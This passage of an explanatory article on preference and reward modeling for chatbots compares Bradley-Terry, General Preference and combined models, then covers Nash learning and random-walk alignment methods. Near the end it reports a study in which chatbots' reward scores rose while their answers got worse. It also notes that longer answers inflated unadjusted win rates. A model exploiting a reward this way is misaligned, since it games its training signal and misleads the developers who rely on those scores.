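Cycles in the test data can't explain these gains. Each RewardBench item pairs a response known to be better with one known to be worse, so a model with the correct scores would get every item right. The extra outputs may help the network learn, especially a small one. A more informative comparison would give the Bradley-Terry model an equally large final layer that still ends in one number.

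The results of training a chatbot are also ambiguous. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using preference models of two sizes and two training methods. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares the chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. In all four settings, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate than Bradley-Terry, but also to longer answers. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower in all four. In one setting, answers averaged 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words) with the General Preference Model and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. The General Preference Model's win rate there was three points higher before the correction and more than one point lower after it.

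### Adding a cyclic part to a score

In two dimensions, the General Preference Model can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. The vectors for the responses in a cycle point all the way around the circle, so some are always less than half a turn clockwise from any new response's vector, and the responses they represent beat the new one. With more dimensions, the model can represent an overall winner, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every cycle.

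They therefore add a score to the vectors:

log odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

The cyclic term is the General Preference Model's product, with vectors of length one, so in the simplest case it lies between −1 and 1. If one response has a score of 2 and three others have scores of 0 and form a cycle, the log odds that the first beats any one of the others are at least 2 − 1 = 1. The first response therefore beats each of them at least 73% of the time, and the other three still form a cycle.

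Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data from UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt. One response beat the other three, which formed a cycle. The models first learned to recognise the overall winner, which raised accuracy from 50% to about 75% because three of the six pairs include that response. They then learned the cycle, except for a General Preference Model with two numbers per response, which failed to. The combined model learned faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers per response and was more accurate at the end.

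Real data showed much smaller differences. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench 2, where a model must usually pick the best of four responses, after training on about 80,000 comparisons:

| Size of language model | Bradley-Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

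The General Preference Model's large advantage on the original RewardBench almost disappears. The combined model scores only one or two points higher than Bradley-Terry, and other design choices change the score by about as much. Removing one of three features from the combined model changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and one of the reduced models scored 71.3%, higher than any complete one. The 8-billion-parameter combined model was also about four points worse than Bradley-Terry at mathematics.

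Huang and colleagues emphasise the part of the benchmark in which several answers are equally correct. On that part, the larger combined model scored 74.5% and Bradley-Terry scored 73.5%. The difference is probably one item, because the reported percentages all fit a total of 102 items.

The split between score and cycle is also imperfect in practice. The cyclic term contains no ranking information only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Some responses could therefore gain up to 0.53 in log odds, on average, from a term meant to favour no response overall. This makes the size of the cyclic term an unreliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are. To measure that, a developer can collect repeated labels on closed loops and use the tests described earlier.

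The training method used with this model gives the cyclic part little weight. In round t, it multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, when the score part has a weight of 1.58. Over three rounds with the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the chatbot's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 44.8%, 1.75 points higher than using both parts at full weight.

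### What to aim for without a best response

A model that predicts pairwise preferences doesn't determine what a chatbot should answer. When preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, every choice loses to another, so none is best. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the best mixture of responses instead of a single best response. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes it as a game in which two copies of a language model each try to produce responses that judges prefer to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its mixture.

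Suppose one player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a draw counts as half a win. Its win rates are:

- against rock, 0.5 + 0.5(p − s)
- against paper, 0.5 + 0.5(s − r)
- against scissors, 0.5 + 0.5(r − p)

Suppose a player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. To win at least as often as they lose against every choice, the player needs p ≥ s, s ≥ r and r ≥ p. All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the player must pick each choice a third of the time. A chatbot trained this way would give each of three cyclic responses equally often, and judges would not prefer any other response to its answers more than half the time.

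When the probabilities in a cycle differ, the solution doesn't produce each response equally often. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6, while C beats A with probability 0.9, the solution produces B two-thirds of the time and A and C one-sixth of the time each. C has the highest Borda score, but B beats it. The mixture includes just enough A and C that no response the opponent chooses wins more than half the time.

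If a Condorcet winner exists, Nash learning always produces it. In the 0.51 example, 51% of judges prefer A to each of the others and 49% rank it last. Nash learning would always answer A, while Bradley-Terry would choose B. A developer may not want a model to follow majorities this strictly. In practice, a penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the trained model less strict about this.

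Finding the mixture is harder than training toward a fixed score. One popular method, self-play preference optimisation, has the language model generate several responses to each prompt, estimates how often each would beat the others, and makes the frequent winners more likely. In rock-paper-scissors, this pushes a model that favours rock towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove convergence guarantees for their own versions, but these apply to the average of the models from all the rounds, so a developer who keeps only the last model isn't covered.

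Huang and colleagues list eight successors to Munos and colleagues' method, most of them from 2024 and 2025. According to Raheja and Pochhi, one of these, EGPO, makes the last model itself converge to the equilibrium. Other work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the two equal players with many players, or with a leader and a follower that responds.

### Moving from one response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang consider Nash learning too pessimistic, because it prepares for the strongest possible opponent. They propose a random walk among responses instead:

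1. Draw a response from the starting model.
2. Draw a replacement. The probability of each candidate is proportional to how often the starting model produces it, multiplied by its odds of beating the current response.
3. Repeat from the new response.

Another measure of preference can replace the odds. After enough steps, the share of time spent on each response settles, and these shares become the target mixture. In an even cycle of three responses, each share is a third, as in Nash learning.

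The table shows how the walk, Nash learning and ordinary training on scores differ on the uneven cycle. It assumes that the starting model produces A, B and C equally often and that preference is measured in log odds. A response's score is its average log odds. Nash learning and training on scores penalize drifting from the starting model equally strongly.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
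| Training on scores | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Nash learning | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Random walk | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Both pairwise methods move probability from C to B, which beats C, but all three methods still produce C most often and A least often. Koriyama and Liang prove that the three methods nearly coincide when the log odds are close to differences of scores, and that most of the effect of small cycles appears by the second step. Even in this strongly cyclic example, two steps give 19%, 39% and 42% for A, B and C. Their argument for the method is mathematical, so we don't yet know whether the method produces better chatbots.

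### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

A Bradley-Terry model takes little compute to run and gives training a fixed target, while in self-play the target moves as the language model changes. The Bradley-Terry model can be worth replacing only if it causes common or serious errors. Shirali and colleagues provide some evidence on how common these errors might be, having repeated their analysis of the electric-vehicle question on 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. Changing how often judges compare the answers could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). The order was therefore stable for most questions despite disagreement between groups, though these were survey answers rather than chatbot responses.

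Better labels may help more than a more flexible model. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single network both to fit comparisons with Bradley-Terry and to predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then used this model and several existing kinds of reward model to train chatbots on prompts unlike those the reward models had seen. With the existing kinds, a chatbot's scores could rise while its answers got worse. The jointly trained model reduced this problem, even when they used only its Bradley-Terry score. But the judge of answer quality was another reward model, and a judge that gives every answer a score can't detect harm from ignoring cycles.

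Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes it as heavily used for learning rewards from preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls its loss a standard component of reward models that output one number, and lists several that build on it, including Skywork-Reward and InternLM2-Reward. The main competitors are language models that write a critique before giving a rating or a verdict. On the three benchmarks other than RewardBench, DeepSeek's critique-writing model scored 64.5% and its Bradley-Terry model scored 64.3%.

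These sources cover published research and openly available reward models, so they don't establish what companies use for their newest commercial systems. Wide use of the Bradley-Terry assumption also doesn't show that it is true, since typical reward datasets can't reveal a preference cycle.
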